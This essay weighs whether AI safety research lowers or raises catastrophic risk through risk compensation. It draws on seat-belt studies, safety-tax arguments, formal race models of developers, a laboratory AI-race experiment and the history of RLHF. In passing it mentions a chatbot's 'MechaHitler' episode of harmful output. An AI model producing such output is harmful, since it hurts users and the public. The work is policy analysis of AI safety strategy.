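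Other participants argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, the company will hire someone less worried, and the public will be just as reassured. Worried staff might also influence their colleagues, keep track of what the company is doing, and report serious wrongdoing. Ellen replied that this treats a collective choice as an individual one. If organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, a whole community might turn against the companies. That answers the replacement problem better than asking individuals to stay away, but a boycott large enough to damage a company's reputation would also remove many of the people most likely to object from inside.

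Ellen would welcome AI company staff who worked like engineers in other industries, who make machines safe by limiting what they are for, where they operate and who uses them. Ellen objects to jobs that are close to ceremonial, in which a researcher can't hope to keep up with the growth of the systems, and would rather the companies admitted that they were racing ahead with local patches. The argument depends on most safety research being like this, which is disputed. If the research reduces danger substantially, the public has some reason to be reassured.

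The claim about recruits is probably the easiest to check, because someone could ask engineers why they joined. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 essay on AI safety's prospects, describes Anthropic as probably the largest employer of safety talent in 2024, adjusted for skill, though with less than half of the total. This fits Ellen's account, but her claim is that a good reputation attracts people who make AI more capable, and the essay's estimate covers only safety researchers. Good pay and interesting work could also explain the pattern. To check the claim about politicians, someone could look for cases in which they cited a company's safety work as a reason not to pass a law.

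### When only careful companies adopt the safeguards

Safety research could also do harm by changing which company leads. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* compares three futures. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

In the first future, which the author thinks is the present course, research is strong and policy is weak. Only careful companies adopt the new safeguards, and the reckless companies' lead keeps growing because investors favour the leader and better models help build the next ones. In the second, both research and policy are weak. Careful companies keep a few checks of their own and stay close enough to regain the lead through luck or a breakthrough. In the third, both are strong, so the law imposes safeguards on everyone and fines those who evade them. The author considers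 the first future the worst.

An example shows why the first future might be worse than the second. Suppose a careful company's own checks delay each new model by a week, and new research leads it to add checks that take another month per model. After four models, the total delay is about one month with only its own checks and about five months with the extra ones. If a good idea saves three months, a lucky company could make up for the one-month delay but not the five-month one.

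The author acknowledges that research could also make the existing checks faster, and that the careful company would then gain ground. The argument therefore applies to research that finds reasons for expensive new safeguards, and it supports research that makes safeguards cheap.

Some evidence suggests that companies adopt safeguards unevenly. According to *Have we already lost?*, many of the safety frameworks that followed Anthropic's were much less strict, many don't mention ending a deployment, and xAI had plausibly broken its own by early 2026. But rivals did publish frameworks after Anthropic did, so its example may have raised standards a little everywhere. Anthropic has since loosened its own framework, which suggests that a careful company under pressure may lower its standards rather than fall behind.

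It is less clear that caution makes a company fall behind its competitors. As an example, the author cites the US government designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. But the author also accepts that the leading companies' models were about equally capable despite large differences in safety. Businesses may prefer a supplier that is less likely to leak their data, and reckless companies may lose time to accidents. The author doubts that these effects are large, since investors have not been pressing for stronger safety rules. Comparing companies' safety standards with their models' capabilities over several years would test this premise better than any single contract. Measuring how much a reckless company in the lead raises the chance of catastrophe would be much harder.

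The post calls for more spending on lobbying and advocacy, ideally without cutting research budgets, but by cutting them if necessary. The third future also needs strong research, because regulators have to know which safeguards to require. Yet by the post's ranking, moving the money could be an improvement even if the lobbying failed, because the world would end up closer to the second future than the first. Readers who find that hard to believe have good reason to doubt the premise that higher safety standards slow a company down.

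## The case that safety research lowers risk even if it invites some

Defenders of AI safety research can accept that a safer model tempts people to take more risks and still hold that the research prevents more harm than it invites. They argue that companies would race ahead even without the research, and that companies adopt safeguards more readily when safeguards are cheap. They also argue that people seldom take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety gain, and that governments need the research to regulate AI.

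### Whether companies would wait

The first step contradicts Wei Dai's claim that leaders hold back a system with visible faults. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that competition can push companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI even though none of them wants the result. A company that stops to fix a danger may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. If Hendrycks and his coauthors are right, companies without good alignment methods would still release their models, using worse methods.

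*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the closure of safety teams at major AI companies as evidence that developers are spending less on safety to go faster. The closures are consistent with the first step, but they don't show what the companies would have done if safety research had never existed.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a good reason to doubt that companies would race ahead regardless. A technology that is hard to make safe may still cause few accidents if people use it only where it is safe. Carlsmith expected self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they were common, and perhaps too safe, since they could have replaced worse human drivers earlier. Developers also have reason to be cautious because accidents cost them money and provoke regulators. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account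 better than it fits an unstoppable race.

Both accounts could be right about different dangers because, as Nielsen argues, markets punish some harms much more than others. Appealing to the race is therefore a good defence of research on dangers that customers don't notice, since those dangers would not have delayed a release anyway, but a weaker defence of research on faults that would drive customers away.

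Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, makes a related argument about individual researchers in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Like Guest and colleagues, he thinks safety researchers usually do little to speed up AI progress by accident, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to. He also thinks others would eventually have developed RLHF. One reader objected that, if so, the original work did nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner.

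His reply is sound, but it applies to the harms as well. If researchers invent a method a year before anyone else would have, the world gets an extra year of better-behaved models and of the sales and investment those models attract. The argument implies that one researcher does less good and less harm, so it can't show which is larger.

### Cheap safeguards and the safety tax

The second step concerns the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe equivalent. On the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, markovial and Dakara describe a worst case in which making a system safe removes all its usefulness, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. In the best case, there is no tax. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between and, following Christiano, name two remedies. Companies and governments can accept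 the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

Dung and Mai point out that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to proceed unsafely. Their extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. This would be safe, but better systems are so valuable that many developers would build them anyway.

Suppose a safeguard would spare a developer an expected loss of 3 from lawsuits and lost customers, and everyone else a loss of 27. If the safeguard costs the developer 5 in delays and lost performance, the developer will release the model without it. If research cuts the cost to 2, the developer will adopt it, and everyone else is safer. This differs from the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe because the developer releases the model in either case, and the research changes only how safe the model is.

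Researchers also have a reason to start early, because adding safety features late is more expensive and sometimes impossible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If researchers waited until everyone feared a danger, companies might have no affordable safeguard to adopt.

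Experiments confirm that making models safer can reduce their general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. In another, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the safer it became, the more general ability it lost. Later methods reduced the loss but did not remove it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers instead added synthetic text to a model's initial training data, which required no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general ability.

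These experiments measure the tax, not how companies respond to it. The prediction that companies will adopt safeguards with a lower tax rests mainly on ordinary economic reasoning, with some support from theory. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a formal model in which developers who face little trade-off between safety and performance keep safety high even when they are equally matched.

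### What seat-belt laws did to driving

The third step is that people seldom take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety gain. Car safety offers some of the best evidence, and commentators already compare AI safety to it. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, likens testing AI without its safeguards to crash-testing cars without seat belts or airbags.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tested Peltzman's theory of risk compensation among drivers. Belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make drivers less careful, more of these people should die. Cohen and Einav used data from every US state and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, when almost every state adopted a belt law, at different times.

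Some earlier studies had found that deaths rose with belt use. Cohen and Einav suspected this was because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so they looked at the changes in belt use that came from new laws. They found that belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

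The federal government's estimate for the same change was 5,536 lives saved, so the safeguard may have saved only about a quarter to a half as many as officials expected. The deaths outside cars don't support blaming the gap on careless driving, as a critic might, and the official estimate may have been too high.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results, extended the data to 2019, and used a newer statistical method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and over time. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. Their main estimates show no rise in deaths outside cars, but some alternative estimates do. For example, when they gave more weight to states with more people, three of four estimates linked switching from a weaker law to a stricter one with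 more deaths outside cars.

The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a small offset, but a complete one is very unlikely. In Cohen and Einav's data, roughly 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 people outside them died on American roads each year. A 5% fall in deaths inside cars saves 1,750 lives, so deaths outside cars would have had to rise by 35% to cancel it.

Other protections give a similar but less tidy picture:

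- **HIV prevention.** Trials of circumcision, preventive drugs and vaccines found little or no extra risk-taking, according to *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China*. In one scenario of that study's model, a vaccine programme averted 23% of infections over ten years. Under the worst-case assumption about riskier behaviour it still averted 18%, which is an offset of about 22%.
- **Face masks.** Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home. They also went to restaurants more often. The researchers could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall.
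- **Cycle helmets.** Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told volunteers that a helmet or a baseball cap was just a mount for an eye tracker. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task that a helmet couldn't make any safer.
- **Vaccination.** *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found that people's behaviour didn't depend on whether they had had the vaccine themselves. They took more risks when vaccination was rising in the population around them.

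The helmet and vaccination studies are the most awkward for defenders of AI safety research. Both suggest that a general feeling of safety can change people's behaviour even when their own protection hasn't improved, and critics fear that a well-behaved chatbot will have this effect on voters and officials. The seat-belt studies are more encouraging. Pedestrians, like people outside an AI company, can be harmed by someone else's carelessness, yet the main estimates show no increase in pedestrian deaths. The comparison is limited, however, because a software company can give its model ten times as many tasks, while drivers can't spend ten times as long on the road.

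### Tools for regulators

The fourth step also comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika, who quote the economist Milton Friedman. He thought that only a crisis produces real change and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Safety methods refined in advance could therefore shape the response to an AI disaster. Their example is anomaly detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs or unusual model behaviour. They think it could be simple and reliable enough by the time of a crisis for governments to write it into regulations.

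Critics who want binding regulation have reason to accept this step, because a law that limits dangerous abilities is hard to enforce if nobody can measure them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation and outside audits, which depend on tests.

A test that gives a regulator grounds to refuse a model can also give it grounds to approve one. Without a trusted test, a cautious regulator might refuse every model, while an impatient one might approve them. Research on testing therefore helps most where the law already requires a company to prove that its model is safe. Without such a law, a company can publish only the results it likes and continue developing the model.

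### Choosing which research to do

Hendrycks and Mazeika defend only some of the work called safety research. They argue that researchers should improve safety relative to general capability, meaning a model's ability at ordinary tasks, and should preferably avoid raising general capability at all. They call accidental gains in general capability "capabilities externalities".

Truthfulness illustrates the distinction. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, or by not asserting what it believes is false. Knowing more facts makes the model more capable in general, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They are similarly wary of training models on users' preferences about everyday tasks, because users prefer smarter models.

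They ask researchers to measure and report a method's effects on both a safety goal and general ability. As an example, they compared image-recognition models by accuracy and by skill at detecting unfamiliar images. More accurate models were generally better at detection, but some methods improved detection with little change in accuracy.

This rule is a good answer to the complaint that safety research improves the product. It doesn't stop companies from relying on the results, since executives could still decide to release a model because of a detector that adds nothing to its abilities. To the objection that safety work creates false confidence and brings deployment forward, Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, though they agreed that people should guard against a false sense of security in future. Their reply is weaker now that OpenAI presents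 its model's better behaviour as a reason to delegate more to it.

A method that improves safety more than capability can still increase danger. Suppose it halves the chance of failure and makes the model 50% more capable. If the damage from a failure grows in proportion to capability, expected damage falls by a quarter. If it grows with the square of capability, expected damage rises by an eighth. Avoiding capability gains removes this problem, but it also rules out many of the methods that companies would most want to adopt. The ideal method would leave performance unchanged.

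### Leaving a technology dangerous on purpose

If safer AI encourages recklessness, it might seem better to leave AI dangerous so that people stay afraid of it. Economists have long joked that a sharp spike in the middle of every steering wheel would make people drive very safely, an idea that a reader's comment on Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* credits to Gordon Tullock.

The spike on the steering wheel would kill some careful drivers in crashes that other people caused, but it would at least threaten the person who chooses the speed. Leaving AI unsafe would be more like pointing the spike at passengers and pedestrians. Executives would risk money and reputation, while much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the release and never agreed to be hurt to build support for stricter laws.

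Medicine has faced a similar question about drugs that prevent HIV infection. *Give PrEP a chance* argues that the field should move on from the idea of risk compensation, and says that later work proved Peltzman's 1975 results wrong. A doctor who withheld such a drug to keep patients frightened would endanger those who stayed careful as well as those who didn't.

Critics can answer that the victims of a later and larger AI disaster won't have consented either. Consent alone therefore can't settle the matter, and if withholding a safeguard really would prevent a far greater disaster, the number of people spared would be a strong reason to withhold it. But a faulty model is much more certain to cause harm than to lead to restraint, as the Pentagon's contract with xAI after the MechaHitler episode suggests.

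The moral objection is also much stronger against a company that withholds a working fix from customers it has a duty to protect than against a researcher who follows Nielsen's advice and works on something other than alignment. The researcher takes no protection away from anyone. Someone can therefore reject deliberate neglect and still think alignment research deserves less money.

### What defenders must concede

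The case fails if the offset reaches 100%, and it becomes weak well before then. Expected harm is the number of uses, times the chance of failure per use, times the damage per failure. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of failure to a fifth. If people use AI twice as much and each failure does twice the damage, expected harm falls by only 20% instead of 80%, which is an offset of 75%. If use and damage both triple, expected harm rises by 80%.

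Seat-belt studies are little help in estimating the last part of that sum, because cars did not become vastly more destructive while belt use rose, whereas AI might become so as safety research advances. Hendrycks and Mazeika calculate that, on simple assumptions, cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe by 90% makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. That is a clear gain if the failure would have ended civilisation whenever it happened, but it may not be if the delay makes a survivable failure fatal, as in the climbing argument.

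Competition also makes the third step harder to defend. In a closer race, companies are less likely to wait for better safeguards, but they also have more reason to use any safety gain to move faster. Ordinary drivers with new seat belts don't face that competition, so defenders who cite the race to show that companies won't wait can't assume that those companies will respond as moderately as drivers do.

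## How much of a safety gain do developers spend on going faster?

There are no good measurements of how AI developers respond to safety gains, and seat-belt studies are a poor guide. Most estimates come from models of developer behavior, in which the share of a safety gain that developers offset by going faster ranges from almost none to more than 100%. The reasons for this range are easiest to see with a single developer.

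### One developer without rivals

Suppose a developer chooses the capability level c of the model it builds. Each unit of capability brings in one unit of profit but adds r to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the profit, so the chance of catastrophe is rc. Building the model costs (k/2)c², so each extra unit of capability costs more than the last. The developer's expected payoff is c(1 − rc) − (k/2)c².

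The payoff is highest where one more unit of capability would add as much danger and cost as profit. This happens when 1 − 2rc − kc = 0, so c = 1/(2r + k). Safety research lowers r. The table shows the effect of halving r from 0.1 to 0.05, first when capability is free and then when it has a moderate cost.

| Cost (k) | Danger per unit (r) | Capability chosen (c) | Chance of catastrophe (rc) | Expected harm (rc²) |
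|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 16.7% | 0.56 |

When capability is free, only danger limits how capable a model the developer builds. If the danger is halved, the developer builds a model twice as capable and the chance of catastrophe stays at 50%, so the offset is complete. With k at 0.2, halving the danger lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 16.7%. It would have fallen to 12.5% if the developer had kept capability the same, so the offset is one third. With k at 1, the offset is only about 9%.

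The offset from halving r is r/(r + k), where r is the original value. It is large when fear of a catastrophe is what stops the developer, as seems to have happened when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It is small when the cost of chips and staff would have stopped the developer anyway, as with a company that is already building the most powerful model it can afford.

The last column of the table shows expected harm if a more capable model also does more damage when it fails, in proportion to c. Expected harm doubles in the first case, much as the climbing argument implies. In the second case it falls by only about 11% instead of 50%, an offset of 78%.

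So far a catastrophe has cost the developer only the profit from this one model. Suppose the developer would also lose something it already has, worth 5, such as its existing business or the lives of its staff. The payoff becomes (c + 5)(1 − rc) − (k/2)c², and the best choice is c = (1 − 5r)/(2r + k). At r = 0.2 the developer builds nothing, so there is no risk. With k at 0.2, the chance of catastrophe rises to 12.5% when safety research lowers r to 0.1, is still 12.5% at r = 0.05, and falls to about 4% only at r = 0.01. This is the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe. It arises here because the developer was careful enough to build nothing at r = 0.2, where a developer with nothing else to lose would have run a 33% risk.

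A safeguard that only appears to work is worse, because the developer builds a more capable model with no safety gain to offset the added risk. If the developer with a cost of 0.2 and nothing else to lose believes that r has fallen to 0.05 when it is still 0.1, it builds a model of capability 3.3, and the true chance of catastrophe rises from 25% to 33%.

### Races between developers

Competition adds a second reason to use a safety gain to go faster, because a company that doesn't may lose to one that does. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this competition. Each company picks a combination of safety and performance from a curve that shows the safest system available at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the whole curve. Companies could then keep the same performance and gain the extra safety, or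 accept more danger per system in exchange for higher performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can use up the entire gain.

The result changes if companies are already at a "performance boundary", where going any further would be prohibitively expensive. They then can't use a safety gain to go faster, so all of it goes into lower risk. The one-developer example shows the same effect if capability is free up to a hard limit of 12. Cutting r from 0.1 to 0.05 leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, because the developer raises capability from 5 to 10. At r = 0.04 the developer would choose 12.5 but is limited to 12, so the chance of catastrophe falls slightly, to 48%. At r = 0.02 it falls to 24%.

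Modeling Cooperation concludes from this that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care about safety. Reckless companies are already at the boundary, while moderately careful ones have room to speed up, and small improvements may just encourage them to do so. Only very large improvements are guaranteed to help. This conclusion assumes that the boundary is fixed. If safety research also helps develop more powerful systems, the boundary moves outwards and some risk compensation returns even for reckless companies, though probably less.

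Some safety gains are harder to trade for speed than others. In the web app's model, a safeguard that stops working as performance rises can reduce risk, and the one-developer example suggests why. Suppose raising capability takes no resources, and a safeguard halves the danger for any model up to a capability of 5 but does nothing for stronger ones. The developer was already at 5 and would lose the protection by going further, so it stays there and the chance of catastrophe falls from 50% to 25%. A safeguard that worked at every level wouldn't have lowered that chance. Safety researchers have good reason to look for methods that will still work on much stronger models, and they usually do, but in a race the limited methods may be the ones whose gains companies can't trade for speed.

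The web app's model can also produce more total risk after a breakthrough than before it. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires the safeguard to work at every level of performance and the winner of the race to be determined by one particular formula. In the example above, the developer with something to lose also ran more risk after a safety gain, even though there was no race. The second condition therefore isn't always necessary, but the first matters in both cases.

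*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* examines how developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one. Safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises, at a rate set by the parameter θ (theta), which measures the safety tax.

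The study varies the price of computing power and holds the quality of safety methods fixed. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is above a threshold and less likely if it is below. The threshold is 1 if safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. In that case, if every developer quadruples its computing power for both, safety and performance double. The extra safety alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster. At θ = 2, the extra performance divides those odds by four, so they end up half as good as before. At θ = 0.5, it divides them by only about 1.4, so the odds improve.

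This suggests that the kind of progress safety researchers make matters. If they find ways to stop safety becoming so much harder as models improve, they lower θ, and developers who get richer may become safer without anyone forcing them to. A one-off improvement leaves θ unchanged. Developers' beliefs also matter in this model, because those who think safety is easy to achieve see less need to spend on it than those who think it is hard. Research that persuades companies that safety is easy could therefore lead them to cut their own safety budgets, which is another way a safety gain can be lost.

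Subsidizing the more careful developer doesn't reliably solve the problem. A large enough subsidy can put one developer beyond its rivals' reach, letting it spend freely on safety and make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes things worse. The benefit of a large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed, so that a developer sure of winning gains nothing by going further.

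### A model that puts a number on the offset

The most specific estimate comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three stand to gain.

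Slowing down makes the period safer in this model because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new level of capability. But the developers don't slow down much, because each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and would fall behind the others by waiting. They put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule held them all to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk.

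Gan then supposes that each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge and lets the developers react. At the old pace, the risk would be 63%. But the developers raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the gain. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the extra capability research gets them to the end of the period only about a month sooner.

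Across the larger improvements he tries, the offset stays between 26% and 34%. When safety research becomes twice as productive, the risk is 44% in the race, but it would be 32% if developers kept to their old pace. By then they are putting 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most they can while keeping 5% for safety. Without that limit, the offset might well be larger.

Developers speed up in this model because, with less danger left, an extra month of waiting removes less of it. The same thing happens under a common rule. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the best common pace is slightly faster, and the risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. Even a well-run industry could therefore go somewhat faster in response to a safety gain. In another of Gan's calculations, every developer must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. Capability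 research rises to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6%, a much smaller improvement than the common rule achieves.

He also considers the case where only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule. Its rivals slow down a little too, cutting capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to everybody. The result counts against the fear that a careful company's restraint is useless or makes its rivals bolder, though how rivals respond depends on the size of the prize.

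The range of 26% to 34% is much less certain than it looks. Gan calls his numbers illustrative. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses how strongly an early arrival affects the prize so that the developers will put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore assumes that developers race this hard and can't show that they do. It also can't be fitted to that pace if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though he argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher. The model also leaves customers' payments out of the developers' payoffs, so it ignores the possibility that a safer product sells better and pays for more research.

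### What players did in a laboratory race

People don't always behave like the developers in a model, so researchers have also run an experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a company racing against one other player, and in every round both chose between safe and unsafe development.

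A safe choice moved the player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if all of them were.

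These rules gave players a strong reason to worry about each other. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 units each. If only one of them always chose safe development and the other always chose unsafe, the safe player would lose and get about 5. By always choosing unsafe development too, that player could tie and expect about 27 units with the maximum risk at 60%, which is still less than each would get if both stayed safe.

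After the first round, players made the unsafe choice about as often in the 60% group (55.8% of the time) as in the 90% group (56.4%). The researchers had planned this comparison before collecting data, and they expected the higher risk to make players more careful. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe development more often, 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics. In the 10% group, 69% of people were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group.

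The rival's previous choice was a much better predictor of whether a player would develop unsafely. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han also emphasise the fear of falling behind, but the evidence for it is weaker. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each player's first choice. The researchers hadn't planned any of these comparisons and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

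The experiment doesn't test whether people take more risks when safety improves, because no player received a safety improvement during the race. A setback also hurt only the winner. If the 60% and 10% groups are treated as before and after a safeguard, the average player's risk on winning fell from about 33% to 6.4%. It would have fallen to 5.6% if behaviour had stayed the same, so the change in behaviour offset only 3% of the reduction in risk. But players had only two speeds, so even if everyone in the 10% group had chosen unsafe development in every round, the offset would have been about 16%. To detect a large offset, an experiment would have to let players keep increasing their speed as the danger fell.

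### How to measure the real offset

Measuring how much of a safety gain developers use to go faster requires three numbers: the risk before a safeguard, the risk with the safeguard if everyone behaved as before, and the risk with the safeguard given how people actually behave. Testing the old and new systems on the same tasks gives an estimate of the first two. The third is hard to estimate, because people's behaviour may have changed for other reasons, such as a better model or a lower price.

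A company could measure the offset among its customers with a randomized trial. It would give a safeguard that leaves the model's abilities unchanged to a random half of its business customers and tell them how often the protected model fails. Over the following months, it would track how many tasks each half delegated, what access they granted to systems such as email and payments, how often a person checked the work, and how much damage failures caused. If the safeguard halves the failure rate and the customers who have it delegate 40% more tasks, the offset is 40%. If they also trust the model with more important work, so that each failure does 20% more damage, the offset is 68%.

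The trial would not measure the developer's own response, which is the one most critics care about. The closest equivalent to the seat-belt studies would be a study of a safeguard that reached companies at different times for reasons unrelated to how much risk they were willing to take, perhaps because one country required it first. Researchers could then compare how soon each company released its next model and how capable that model was. Any estimate would be rough, because there are only a few frontier developers and a company that speeds up also changes what its rivals do.

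Before a company sees test results for a new safeguard, the people responsible for the launch could record what they would release, to whom and when, at several possible failure rates. An outside auditor could hold the record and compare it with what the company did. If the plans hardly varied with the failure rate, danger wasn't holding the company back, and most of the safety gain would survive. If a lower failure rate brought the launch forward by six months or added new permissions, the plans would show how much of the gain the company meant to give up. The record would cover only failures common enough to show up in tests, so it would leave out catastrophes that haven't happened.

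## Did RLHF speed up the release of powerful AI?

RLHF is the usual example in arguments that safety research speeds up AI. Researchers who worried about powerful AI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. RLHF clearly improved the product, but it is much less certain how long AI companies would have taken to build something comparable without it.

### How RLHF works

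A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It can then write fluently, but it doesn't reliably do what people ask. OpenAI researchers once asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, what a list in a piece of code was for, and it replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI tackled this. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This first stage is known as supervised training. RLHF then added three steps:

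1. **Collect comparisons.** The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and contractors ranked them from best to worst.
2. **Train a reward model.** A second model learned from the rankings to give any answer a score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is 2.
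3. **Train the language model against the reward model.** The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People didn't have to read these answers, so a modest number of human judgements went a long way.

Training a model on contractors' rankings of its answers can make it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a customer asks for a summary of a medicine leaflet. One answer gets the dose wrong, another goes off topic, and a third is short and accurate. Contractors rank the third answer first, and training on that ranking makes the model less likely to hurt someone and customers more likely to keep using it.

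OpenAI's safety and commercial goals overlapped heavily because most of the prompts came from its own customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were partly aligning the model to what those customers found valuable. The overlap wasn't complete, because the new model usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. When told to write something toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

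### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI called the new models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest one's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters over those from the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Some measures of safety improved too. On summaries and similar tasks, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It was no less biased than GPT-3.

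RLHF also used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it had helped users more than making the model 100 times larger. For their customers' tasks, they thought spending more on alignment would be a better investment than training a bigger model. This is strong support for critics' claim that alignment work improves the product.

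To estimate how much RLHF sped up AI releases, though, we need to compare it with the next-best method as well as with GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size fine-tuned only with supervised learning. That lead was smaller than its lead over GPT-3, but still large.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained partly with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in a reader comment on Christiano's 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. UBS's analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster. It is hard to tell how much RLHF contributed to this growth because most people got RLHF, a chat interface, free access and a stronger underlying model at the same time.

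### Christiano's case that the speed-up was small

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then other people would have had strong reasons to develop it.

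He also doubted that slower progress would have made AI much safer, because if developers avoid a method that makes models useful, people underestimate what the models can do, and investment jumps when they find out. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would oppose new ones.

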